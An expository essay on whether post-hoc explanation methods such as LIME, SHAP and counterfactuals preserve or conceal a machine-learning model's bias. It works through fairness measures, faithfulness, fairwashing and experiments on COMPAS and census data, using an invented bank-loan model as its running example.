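# Whether explanations of a machine-learning model should reveal its bias, and how they can hide discrimination

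## Post-hoc explanations, biased models and the question between them

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's decisions that a separate method, or the model itself, produces without changing the model. People want such explanations because many models in lending, hiring, medicine and criminal justice are black boxes, whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose reasoning from one to the other can't be read. Some of these models are also biased, which here means that their decisions differ systematically with a characteristic such as sex or race, whether or not the difference is wrongful.

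Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan. She earns £42,000 a year and owes £10,000. The bank's model gives her 47 points, and the bank lends from 50 upwards. One explanation of the refusal mentions only debt: had she owed £8,500, she would have got the loan. Another mentions her sex: a man with the same income and the same debts would have got it. Both are true if the model works like this, with money in thousands of pounds:

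score = 35 + income − 2 × debt − 10 if the applicant is a woman

The model's developer should want the second explanation, or at least not the first alone. Someone who reads only about debts has no reason to suspect a fault, whereas a developer who learns of the ten-point deduction for women can remove it. The bank's complaints department may well prefer the first explanation. No real lender would need an explanation method for a formula this short, but with a short formula we can check each method's explanation against what the model does.

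### LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and it needs nothing from a model except its outputs. It starts from the case to explain and generates many altered copies: for a text, copies with some of the words missing; for a loan file, copies with other incomes, other debts or the other sex. It runs every copy through the model and records the result. Each copy then gets a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original, and LIME fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the weighted results. The coefficients of the simple model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME picks the simple model $g$ that makes this total as small as possible:

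$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl[f(z)-g(z)\bigr]^2+\Omega(g)$$

The sum runs over the altered copies $z$. The square bracket is the error $g$ makes in imitating the black box $f$ on one copy, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. The weights $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ give more weight to errors near the case $x$. The user picks the distance $D$ and the width $\sigma$, and so decides how close to $x$ a copy must be to carry much weight.

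A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a black box and serves as its explanation. LIME's surrogate is local, meaning it is good only near one case, while other methods fit a single global surrogate to all cases. LIME should recover the true weights in the bank's formula, +1, −2 and −10, if it keeps all three features. But Ribeiro and colleagues cap the number of features, choosing the most useful ones first and fitting weights only to those. If incomes and debts vary widely among applicants, a cap of two can exclude sex, because the other two features account for more of the variation in scores. Ribeiro and colleagues also concede that a straight line may not fit a model that bends sharply even close to the case. They suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing the user the result.

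In their best example, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism reached 94% accuracy on posts kept back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which could not be seen from the accuracy figure. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Much of the hope that explanations will expose prejudice is that they will reveal a model's reliance on sex and race in the same way.

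SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, divides a single prediction among the features in the way that the Shapley value in game theory divides a payoff among players. It begins from a base value, the average prediction over all cases, and accounts for the distance between that average and the prediction at hand. The score of feature $i$ is

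$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all $M$ features and $v(S)$ is the expected output given only the values of the features in $S$. The bracket is the change in that expectation when feature $i$ is also known. The fractions in front average this change over every order in which one could learn the features. The scores add up exactly to the prediction, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They proved that these are the only additive scores with local accuracy and two further properties: absent features score zero, and a feature's score does not fall when the model changes to rely on it more.

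For a linear model with independent features, the formula reduces to the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average. Suppose the bank's applicants earn £40,000 and owe £8,000 on average, and half of them are women. The average score is then 54.

| Feature | This applicant | Average | Weight | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (£000) | 42 | 40 | +1 | +2 |
| Debt (£000) | 10 | 8 | −2 | −4 |
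| Sex (woman = 1) | 1 | 0.5 | −10 | −5 |

The three scores take the applicant from 54 points to 47. SHAP correctly identifies sex as the largest single influence, with a score of −5. But a man with the same file would have 57 points, ten more. SHAP compares the applicant with the average of all applicants, half of whom are women, so anyone who reads −5 as the effect of being a woman rather than a man underestimates that effect by a factor of two.

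The order in which SHAP adds features matters when a deduction depends on two of them together. Suppose the bank deducts the ten points only from women who owe more than £9,000, and that half of the men and half of the women owe that much. The average deduction is 2.5 points and this applicant loses all ten, so SHAP has 7.5 points to divide between sex and debt. Adding her sex first assigns 2.5 points to sex and 5 to debt, and adding her debt first does the reverse. SHAP averages the two orders, so it attributes 3.75 points, half of the total, to debt, even though only women lose points.

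Scores of this kind can still distinguish between people who receive the same output from the model. In *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations*, Jain, Reddy and Ghosh (2020) imagine two people from a favoured racial group who both receive an output of 0.9. The base value is 0.4, and age adds 0.1 for both. Race adds 0.3 and income 0.1 for the first person, while race adds 0.1 and income 0.3 for the second. The first person's favourable result therefore depends much more on race, which the output alone does not show.

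The two explanations of the loan refusal at the start were both counterfactual explanations, meaning statements of what would have to change in a case for the decision to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed them as something a lay person could use without understanding the model: an applicant refused on £30,000 a year learns that £45,000 would have been enough. To find one, they search for an altered case $x'$ that solves

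$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2+d(x,x')$$

The first term pulls the output towards the desired result $y'$, and the second keeps the altered case close to the real one. The results depend heavily on the distance $d$. Wachter and colleagues recommend adding up the absolute changes, each divided by the typical spread of that feature. This tends to produce explanations that change only a few features. They tried several distances on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. With unscaled distances, the search produced a grade-point average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. When they scaled each feature by its spread, it produced 3.5 and 2.9 for the same two students.

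In a second result, the search for what would bring each student to the average predicted grade changed the black students' race to white and left the white students' race alone. That is good evidence of bias in the network, since a counterfactual that changes a person's race shows that the person's treatment depends on race. Wachter and colleagues stress that a counterfactual that leaves race alone proves nothing about whether race mattered. For the bank's applicant, for example, "had you owed £8,500" is true, but she still lost ten points because of her sex. Generating several counterfactuals at once helps somewhat. *Explanations as Bias Detectors* (Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues, 2025) does this with DiCE, a program that looks for a varied set of realistic counterfactuals. Even so, Wachter and colleagues expected large-scale statistics to uncover systematic bias better than explanations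 of individual decisions could.

### Discrimination and how to measure it

A protected attribute is a characteristic on which discrimination is prohibited or suspect. Britain's *Equality Act 2010* lists nine: sex, race, disability, age, sexual orientation, religion or belief, pregnancy and maternity, gender reassignment, and marriage and civil partnership. A proxy is a feature that correlates with a protected attribute and can carry its influence. *On Explaining Unfairness* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) gives postcodes as a proxy for race, personality tests for disability and keywords in a CV for gender. Marital status can also be a proxy for sex, and it reveals sex completely if the file records "husband" or "wife".

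European and British law distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. Under the EU's *Council Directive 2004/113/EC* (2004), on access to goods and services, direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of sex. Indirect discrimination means applying an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The British Act makes the same distinction for its own list of protected characteristics, and its section on direct discrimination allows a similar justification only for age. American lawyers use the terms disparate treatment and disparate impact.

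The bank's ten-point deduction for women is direct discrimination. If the bank instead deducted ten points from part-time workers, most of whom were women, that would be indirect discrimination unless the bank could justify it. An explanation only has to list sex as a factor to reveal the direct discrimination. To recognise the indirect discrimination, a reader would also need to know who works part-time, even if the explanation correctly listed every factor, including part-time work.

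Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, dismiss "fairness through unawareness", or deleting the protected attribute, as ineffective because a model can often predict the attribute from other features. Papanikou and colleagues add that deleting it can increase the influence of these proxies. Researchers therefore measure results instead. The table below gives invented results for 100 men and 100 women who apply to a bank.

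| | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | |
| Approved, of all applicants | 60 of 100 (60%) | 38 of 100 (38%) | 22 points |
| Approved, of those who would repay | 48 of 60 (80%) | 26 of 40 (65%) | 15 points |
| Approved, of those who would not repay | 12 of 40 (30%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 10 points |

Demographic parity requires the same approval rate for both groups. The demographic parity gap, the difference between the two rates, is 22 points here. Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, looks only at people who deserve the good result: those who would repay should have the same chance of a loan whatever their sex, and in the table they miss that by 15 points. Equalized odds is stricter and requires equal rates among those who would repay and also among those who would not. In the notation of Hardt and colleagues, with $\hat Y$ the decision,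 $Y$ the true outcome and $A$ the group,

$$\Pr\{\hat Y=1\mid A=0,\,Y=y\}=\Pr\{\hat Y=1\mid A=1,\,Y=y\},\qquad y\in\{0,1\}$$

These measures can conflict. If a bank could foresee who would repay and lent to exactly those people, it would satisfy equalized odds but still show a parity gap of 20 points, because 60 of the men and 40 of the women would repay. Hardt and colleagues take this as an objection to demographic parity. They also point out that a bank can reach parity by choosing carefully among the men and carelessly among the women, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. But demographic parity has a large practical advantage, because it is the only one of the three that doesn't require knowing true outcomes, and a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

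Another family of measures starts from the individual. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, laid down the principle that similar individuals should get similar treatment, which leaves open what counts as similar. A narrower version is easier to compute: change only the group that the case names and see how far the output moves. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, do this for hate-speech detectors and define the individual unfairness of a text $x$ that mentions group $g$ as

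$$IU(x)=\Bigl|\,f_{\hat y}(x)-\frac{1}{|G\setminus\{g\}|}\sum_{g'\in G\setminus\{g\}}f_{\hat y}\bigl(x^{(g')}\bigr)\Bigr|$$

where $f_{\hat y}$ is the probability of the label the model chose, $G$ is the set of groups, and $x^{(g')}$ is the same text with another group's name in it. Suppose a detector rates a comment about Muslims as toxic with probability 0.80, and the same comment with probability 0.60 when it is about Christians and 0.50 when it is about Jews. The average of the last two is 0.55, and the individual unfairness is 0.25. For the woman at the bank the corresponding figure is ten points. The weak spot is again the proxy. The bank that penalises part-time work scores zero on this test, because changing the sex on the form and nothing else leaves the part-time job where it was.

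This swap is easy to confuse with a counterfactual explanation. Fragkathoulas and colleagues note that a counterfactual explanation shows what change would alter the decision, whereas a test of counterfactual fairness changes the group and checks whether the decision stays the same.

Even with all these measures, people still need explanations to find bias, for two reasons. The first is that group measures can show a gap but not its source. They depend only on decisions, groups and outcomes, and Hardt and colleagues prove that no test of that kind can tell apart certain situations that most people would judge differently. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the example of two loan applicants who are alike except for their group. Both get the loan, but the model penalizes one more for debt and gives the other more credit for income.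 Comparing approvals would not reveal this difference. The second reason is access to data. A refused applicant has only a letter from the bank, and Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2021), in *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?*, observe that the people who receive explanations often lack the data to calculate any fairness measure themselves.

### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

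The value of that letter depends on how well it matches the model, and it can match in several ways. Fidelity is the share of cases in which a surrogate gives the same output as the model. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what drove the decision. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers kept conflating faithfulness and plausibility, and most later work uses their definitions.

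The rule "refuse anyone who owes more than £9,000" could serve as a surrogate for the bank's model. It might agree with the model on nine applications out of ten, which is high fidelity, and a loan officer would find it plausible. But it is not faithful, because it omits a factor that the model uses in every score. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that treating fidelity as proof of faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. That assumption looks weak in the cases that matter here, since a model that deducts points for being a woman and one that deducts them for the word "wife" will agree on every married couple.

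Plausibility is an even worse guide to faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would do better at their task, although the highlighting has no connection with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgements of quality. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, as when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning.

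The usual tests change the input instead. One deletes the features that the explanation ranks highest and checks whether the prediction changes (comprehensiveness). Another keeps only those features and checks whether the prediction stays the same (sufficiency). *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) applies both tests to legal texts, and still names SHAP and LIME as the methods drawing interest in law and healthcare. Jacovi and Goldberg expected every method to fail somewhere, because an explanation simpler than the model must leave something out. They called for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no.

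Researchers have not settled how to assign those degrees. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available tests rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions from one task or model to the next. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that training methods which made explanations more plausible improved their fidelity less consistently, and that one method made models more robust against a misleading shortcut while lowering fidelity. (The word "fidelity" there means how well an explanation captures the model's decision process, which is closer to faithfulness as defined above.)

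### The two positions

One position is that an explanation should accurately reflect any bias in the model. Dai and colleagues argue that it should not make a fair model look unfair or an unfair model look fair. An explanation that meets both requirements is called fairness-preserving.

Others warn that explanations often fail to reveal a model's bias, even when nobody intends to hide it. Someone who wants a model to look fair can also choose an explanation that hides its bias, a practice known as fairwashing. Popoola and Sheppard go furthest, holding that post-hoc methods are structurally incapable of certifying that a model's decisions are fair.

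Explanations should reveal a model's bias, even though they often hide it. Dai and colleagues hold both views, and they ask for fairness-preserving explanations because they found that existing methods can mislead even without an adversary. A conflict arises only if one reads Jain and colleagues' hypothesis, that biased models have biased explanations, as a general law. Whether that law holds is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between a SHAP score, a surrogate model and a paragraph of text from a language model.

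## What it means for an explanation to preserve a model's bias

To test whether an explanation is fairness-preserving, Dai and colleagues propose two comparisons between explanation and model, one for groups and one for individuals.

### Comparing groups

The group comparison needs a surrogate $E_f$ for the black-box model $f$, and a measure of group fairness $\mathcal{M}$, such as the demographic parity gap. The surrogate preserves the model's fairness when

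$$\bigl|\mathcal{M}(f(x))-\mathcal{M}(E_f(x))\bigr|\le\epsilon$$

In practice one runs the model on a set of cases and calculates the gap, then does the same with the surrogate. The two gaps may differ by at most $\epsilon$, a small tolerance that the user sets.

In the invented bank results above, the model approved 60 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women, a gap of 22 points. A surrogate that approves 59 men and 39 women has a gap of 20 points, so it passes if its gap may differ from the model's by up to three points. Another surrogate might copy the model's decision on every man but approve 20 of the women whom the model refuses. It agrees with the model in 180 of 200 cases, so its fidelity is 90%, but its gap is only two points, and anyone who judged the bank by it would think the bank nearly even-handed. If the model had no gap, the same number of errors could give its surrogate a gap of 20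 points. Dai and colleagues want a separate test because fidelity counts all errors equally, whichever group they affect.

The bias measure $\mathcal{M}$ must include the direction of the gap between groups as well as its size. If it includes only the size, a surrogate that favours women by 22 points counts as preserving the bias of a model that favours men by 22 points. Dai and colleagues keep the direction in their experiment by always subtracting the same group's rate from the other's.

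They acknowledge two difficulties. LIME and SHAP explain one case at a time, so there is no single surrogate to run on everybody, and most group measures need true outcomes. To address the first, they suggest calculating the gap between groups among the altered copies that LIME generates around each case, for both the model and the local surrogate, and repeating this for every case in the data. That makes the second problem worse, because the copies are synthetic and have no record of repayment or default, so demographic parity is the only measure left.

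The local version of the test mostly detects direct use of the protected attribute. LIME usually varies each feature separately, so the copies marked as women are no more likely to be listed as working part-time than the copies marked as men. If a bank penalises part-time work, and so refuses many more women, there would be hardly any gap between the two groups of copies.

### Comparing individuals

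For individuals, Dai and colleagues take a case $x$ and a copy $x'$ in which only the group has changed. They require that

$$E_{f(x)}-E_{f(x')}\approx f(x)-f(x')$$

so the explanation should change as much as the output does. SHAP meets this for the bank's applicant. Her scores were +2 for income, −4 for debt and −5 for sex, and a man with the same file would have +2, −4 and +5. The model's output differs by ten points between the two, and so does the score for sex.

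The formula leaves something open, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge. The right-hand side is a number, while the left-hand side may be the difference between two lists of scores, and they don't say how to compare the two. This matters most for a kind of model described by Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, which reaches the same decision about two people for different reasons. Suppose the bank uses a separate formula for each sex:

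men: score = 35 + income − 2 × debt

women: score = 35 + 1.25 × income − 3 × debt

A man and a woman who each earn £40,000 and owe £10,000 both score 55 and get their loans. If each owed £2,000 more, he would score 51 and she would score 49, below the bank's minimum of 50. The model deducts more points for a woman's debt than for a man's, although this doesn't affect the result for these two applicants.

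The right-hand side of the formula is zero for this pair. If we compare the two explanations entry by entry, the formula requires them to be identical, so a faithful explanation fails because it shows a heavier penalty for debt in the woman's case. If we compare only the totals, the faithful explanation passes, but so do many misleading ones. SHAP scores always add up to the output minus the base value, so their totals differ by the right amount however the points are divided among the features. An explanation of the bank's original model that attributed the whole ten-point deduction to debt would also pass. Requiring each entry to change as much as the model's use of that feature changes would repair the formula, but that is the same as requiring faithfulness.

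Dai and colleagues set no rule for the protected attribute's score. A score of zero for sex may only mean that a correlated feature has absorbed its influence. Some methods for making models fairer, including the one Hardt and colleagues proposed, use the protected attribute on purpose. For a model made fairer this way, a score of zero might be a bad sign.

### A version of LIME that penalises the mismatch

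To the total that LIME minimises when it picks a simple model $g$, Dai and colleagues add a second penalty, $\psi$, for getting the fairness wrong. The total becomes

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl[f(z)-g(z)\bigr]^2+\lambda_1\Omega(g)+\lambda_2\,\psi(f,g)$$

The sum is LIME's imitation error near the case $x$, $\Omega(g)$ is its penalty for complexity, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the two penalties. They use the group comparison above for $\psi$, with demographic parity as the measure.

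With a cap of two features, ordinary LIME may explain the bank's model by income and debt alone, dropping the protected attribute, sex. That surrogate gives male and female copies the same prediction while the model does not, so $\psi$ is large. If $\lambda_2$ is high enough, a surrogate that keeps sex and drops income or debt gets a better total, even though it matches the model less closely.

Dai and colleagues tried this on data about COMPAS, a system that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found racial bias in the system. The researchers trained a three-layer neural network on the data, explained every case with both the original and the modified LIME, and compared the average mismatch as the number of altered copies grew. They called the results promising, and described the method as a provocation to start a conversation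 rather than a full proposal.

That modesty is appropriate because the trial scored both versions by $\psi$, the quantity that the modified version minimises, which gave that version a built-in advantage. The trial can show that LIME is able to carry a parity gap over into its surrogates, but it doesn't measure how much fidelity is lost by doing so or whether people reading the explanations would notice the bias.

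### Who needs to see the bias

Dai and colleagues argue for the requirement by pointing out that people use explanations to debug models, check compliance with regulations, decide what to do next, and justify or contest decisions. An explanation that fails to preserve the bias can undermine each of these uses. The bank's compliance officer approves the ten-point deduction, and the applicant pays off £1,500 of debt when she could have complained of discrimination. False alarms can also do harm, since a developer may remove a useful feature from a sound model.

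Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson (2021) similarly argued in *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?* that a complete software tool for explaining models should also reveal unfairness. They drew up nine requirements and checked four tools against them on the COMPAS data: the coefficients of a logistic regression, the feature importances of a random forest, LIME, and IBM's AI Explainability 360. None of the four let users mark an attribute as sensitive and examine its influence, and only IBM's included a fairness measure. The researchers recorded whether each tool had a function, not how well it worked, so their results are weak evidence of how much bias each tool's explanations would convey.

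Two of their examples are more informative on that point. The logistic regression's coefficients showed that being under 25 and being African American contributed most to a "high risk" label. A logistic regression is simple enough to serve as its own explanation, so it needed no surrogate model, which could have lost the bias. The random forest's importances gave the size of each feature's influence but not its direction. Such an explanation can rank race near the top without showing which race the model disfavours.

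The people who most need a bias-preserving explanation cannot check whether they have one. Dai and colleagues concede that their tests require considerable access to the model, and think the tests are better suited to choosing an explanation method than to auditing a single explanation. The bank's applicant therefore has to trust that somebody else tested the method and that the bank used it as tested.

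### The objection that bias can be measured directly

Someone with enough access to run these tests could also count directly how many men and women get loans. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) make this point in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, a review of 175 articles that connect explanations with fairness. They grouped the articles' arguments into seven claims and found serious objections to all seven.

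| What explanations supposedly do | Objection in Deck and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Help achieve fairness in general | Too vague; people can find a fully transparent model unfair |
| Let people report whether a model meets a formal measure of fairness | A low score for the protected attribute is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal outcomes between groups |
| Let people find the sources of unfairness | The answer depends on assumptions about what is unfair and what causes what |
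| Let people reduce unfairness | Removing differences between groups can favour patterns that fit the majority |
| Help people judge fairness | Explanations can mislead them |
| Make people see a system as fairer | They may come to trust an unfair system |
| Let people apply their own ideas of fairness | LIME and SHAP give poor cues about unequal outcomes |

Comparing approval rates requires no explanation method, and some of the literature Deck and colleagues discuss concludes that fairness audits don't need one either. Deck and colleagues think that relying on people's judgement may be unnecessary and even misleading when a regulator cares mainly about unequal outcomes.

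The objection is right about the size of a gap. Dai and colleagues' group formula includes $\mathcal{M}(f(x))$, the model's bias, so nobody can certify that a surrogate preserves the bias without first measuring it. A bank that had measured it could print the approval rates for men and women on every refusal letter, and applicants would learn more about the gap from those two numbers than from any surrogate.

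But the applicant still wouldn't know whether she was denied this loan because of her sex, and the bank wouldn't know whether to remove a deduction for women or a penalty for part-time work. Direct measurement can partly answer these questions too, because anyone who can query the model can change the sex on the file and see whether the decision changes. But the applicant has only her letter. So the objection weakens the case for using explanations as evidence for auditors much more than the case for making the explanations people receive accurate about bias.

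Several of the seven claims depend on that accuracy, because people can't use explanations to report on unfairness, find its sources or judge it if the explanations don't show it. The claim about perceptions is the exception, since hiding the bias may make a system seem fairer. Deck and colleagues would replace the aim of making systems seem fair with that of appropriate perceptions, which are positive only if the system is fair. This is close to what Dai and colleagues require of explanations, but it applies to readers' perceptions.

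Deck and colleagues also object that many of the articles treat any reliance on a protected attribute as unfair without saying why, a problem that more accurate explanations would not fix. In university admissions, some applicants can afford coaching and a second attempt at the test and others can't, so the same test result may predict different things for different groups. A model that takes race into account may then be both more accurate and fairer. A faithful explanation of this model would list race as a factor, which would alarm some readers. Under the formulas of Dai and colleagues, the explanation is not at fault because it shows what the model does, but no explanation method can settle whether the model ought to do it.

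### The demand that explanations ignore the group

There is a rival idea of what a fair explanation looks like. In their survey of the field, Popoola and Sheppard define an explanation function $E$ as fair when

$$P\bigl(E(X)\in\cdot\mid X_{\text{rel}}=x_{\text{rel}},A=a\bigr)=P\bigl(E(X)\in\cdot\mid X_{\text{rel}}=x_{\text{rel}},A=b\bigr)$$

for any two groups $a$ and $b$. $X_{\text{rel}}$ stands for the features that are relevant to the task, leaving out the protected attribute $A$ and its proxies. Among people who are alike in the relevant features, explanations should follow the same distribution in every group. One of the axioms that they draw from this concerns a single person: switch the protected attribute, leave everything else as it is, and the explanation should stay about the same.

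The motive is that institutions should judge everyone by the same standards. A lender that assesses men mainly on credit score and women mainly on employment history treats them unequally, even if it approves equal shares of both. According to Popoola and Sheppard's credit paper, American lending law prohibits this. When a model applies the same standards to everyone, the two demands are compatible, because the output doesn't change with the group and neither should the explanation. They conflict when the model uses the protected attribute, because Dai and colleagues then want the explanation to change with the group, which Popoola and Sheppard's definition forbids.

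Suppose a bank keeps its biased model and imposes the definition on its explanation method. SHAP's scores have to add up to the distance between the average of 54 and the applicant's own score, which is −7 for the woman and +3 for a man with the same file. Two identical lists can't add up to both. The method must either drop the ten points or move them out of the list, for instance by starting from a different average for each sex:

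| | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Average for own sex | 49 | 59 |
| Income | +2 | +2 |
| Debt | −4 | −4 |
| Sex | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 47 | 57 |

Now the scores for income, debt and sex are identical and the sums are correct. The whole deduction is in the first row, so a letter that listed only the scores would leave it out. The explanation satisfies the definition because it no longer shows how the model treats women.

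Separate starting points can also produce false alarms, as Popoola and Sheppard show in the credit paper. One applicant earns $60,000 in a group that averages $50,000, and another earns $62,000 in a group that averages $55,000. Even if the model weighs income identically for both, an explanation that starts from each group's average would credit the first with 10 and the second with 7. If both explanations start from the first group's average, the figures are 10 and 12, which reflect the applicants' actual incomes. Popoola and Sheppard therefore require a common starting point for any two people whose explanations they compare.

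The survey by Popoola and Sheppard describes a method by Wang and Wu that evens out the distribution of explanations between groups without retraining the model. Popoola and Sheppard warn that equalising SHAP scores doesn't remove the causes of the disparity, and that fair explanations don't make a fair model. If the model is biased, the equalised explanations are less faithful than the ones they replace.

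### Using the same demand to test the model

The definition is much more useful as a test of the model, with the explanation method held fixed. If a faithful method gives two similar people different explanations, the difference must come from the model. One measure in the survey, Explanation Difference, switches each person's protected attribute, adds up the absolute changes in the feature scores, and averages the totals over everyone. For the bank's original formula, the result is ten, the size of the deduction. Both the test and the measure require a faithful method, and according to Popoola and Sheppard, no method that uses only a model's outputs can guarantee faithfulness.

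Switching the attribute alone is a weak test, because the altered person may have a rare combination of traits, such as one group's race and the other group's postcode. In the credit paper, Popoola and Sheppard instead compare each person with a real one from the other group who had the same actual outcome and similar finances. They match only on features that are relevant to the ability to repay, lawful for lenders to use and not strong proxies for the attribute. A woman who works part-time may therefore be paired with a man who works full-time, and a penalty for part-time work would then appear in the pair's explanations.

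They applied this to neural networks trained on German Credit, a standard set of 1,000 loan records. An ordinary network gave 68% of people the same decision as their match but for different reasons, and about 24% a different decision for different reasons. Adjusting the decision thresholds afterwards, as Hardt and colleagues proposed, raised the first figure to 92%. This is the sum of the two earlier figures, so the adjustment seems to have evened out decisions without changing the reasoning. When Popoola and Sheppard instead penalised differences between explanations during training, the share of people given the same decision for different reasons fell to 17%. The network became somewhat worse at ranking good borrowers above bad ones (its AUC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one, fell from 0.74 to 0.69).

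These percentages probably overstate the bias. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that imperfect matches produce some difference even for a model that treats everyone alike. In their tests on American census data, they matched people on capital gains and losses, working hours and occupation, but left out education because it might be a proxy for sex. Two matched people can therefore have very different educations, and their explanations will then differ even if the model treats education the same way for men and women. That difference counts as bias only if education is an illegitimate basis for the prediction.

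In *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured how much poor matches affect a fairness test. They picked 100 pairs of similar people from the two groups, calculated everyone's SHAP scores, and tested whether the scores differed between the groups. They counted a model's reasoning as unfair if the p-value was 0.05 or below. On most datasets, models trained only on features with little connection to the protected attribute had p-values close to 1. On German Credit, such a model's p-value was 0.525, because the 200 test records contained too few similar pairs. When they searched all 1,000 records for better matches, it rose to 0.708.

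When the matches are good, the test responds to changes in the model. Wang and colleagues took logistic regressions, whose weights anyone can read, and gradually raised the weight on the protected attribute from zero. On all nine datasets, the score fell as the weight rose, and two other explanation methods gave nearly the same results as SHAP. This is good evidence that the test works for simple models, which are the easiest to explain faithfully.

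Developers can also build the test into training, provided that the only way to pass it is to change the model. In *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) explain each case twice, once starting from each group's average, and penalise the model if the two explanations differ. They treat the averages as fixed during training, since training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shifting the starting points, much as the bank did in the table above. But for a linear model, the penalty depends on each feature's weight times the difference between the groups' averages, so if men who repay earn more than women who repay, the model is penalised for using income at all. The credit paper, by the same two researchers, calls this term spurious because it reflects differences between the groups rather than discrimination by the model.

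A model can pass a test of this kind and still produce very unequal results for different groups. Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary network on the COMPAS data, and it passed with an average score of 0.619. Similar people from the two racial groups received similar explanations, and race itself pushed neither group's predictions in a consistent direction. Yet the demographic parity gap was 24 points, compared with 13 in the data. This can happen when the groups differ in features like prior offences, which the model counts the same way for everyone. An explanation that preserved the parity gap would have to show a large difference between the groups, while one that preserved the model's treatment of similar people would show almost none. Anyone who says that an explanation preserves a model's bias therefore has to say which measure of bias they mean.

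## Experiments in which explanations revealed bias

In 2020 Jain and colleagues examined SHAP scores for race to test their hypothesis that biased models have biased explanations. In a fair model, the score for race should be close to zero for everyone, or at least similar for people of different races.

They first calculate SHAP scores for every person in the data, then compare the scores for the protected attribute according to the chosen measure of fairness. For demographic parity, they average the absolute scores over everyone and treat an average well above zero as a violation. For equal opportunity, they measure how far apart the two groups' scores are among only the people who deserved the favourable result. For equalized odds, they also make this comparison among everyone else. Finally, they shuffle the attribute, which gives everyone a random race but keeps the number of people of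 each race the same, and measure again to see how large the figures can get by chance.

They ran the test on the COMPAS data and compared African American and Caucasian defendants.

| | Race | Shuffled race |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the score, all defendants | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Distance between the races, defendants who did not reoffend | 0.100 | 0.012 |
| Distance between the races, defendants who reoffended | 0.110 | 0.010 |

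The Wasserstein distance is the average amount one group's scores would have to shift to match the other's. The rows are consistent if white defendants typically gained about 0.05 from their race and black defendants lost about 0.05. Jain and colleagues did find that being white made a low-risk label more likely and being black made it less likely.

However, they had no access to COMPAS, so they trained a mimic to predict its labels from the defendants' records, including race, and explained the mimic instead. The mimic's AUC was 0.83, so it did not reproduce COMPAS exactly. If COMPAS relied on something that correlates with race and is missing from the records, the mimic could have used race as a substitute. The experiment is good evidence that SHAP can reveal a model's use of race, but weaker evidence about COMPAS. It also involved only one biased model, so it could not show whether the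 scores grow with the bias.

### Three census datasets

Papanikou and colleagues compared models with different amounts of bias. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained one forest on the Adult dataset, from the 1994 US census, and two others on 2023 census survey data for California and Louisiana. For each forest, they explained 100 favourable predictions for men and 100 for women (50 each in Louisiana) and compared the average scores for sex. They also ran DiCE on people with unfavourable predictions and counted how often the counterfactual changed the person's sex.

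| Dataset | Parity gap, men minus women | Difference in LIME score for sex | Difference in SHAP score for sex | Extra share of women's counterfactuals that change sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.165 | 0.132 | 0.014 | 43 points |
| California | 0.108 | 0.116 | 0.076 | 10 points |
| Louisiana | 0.256 | 0.216 | 0.194 | 16 points |

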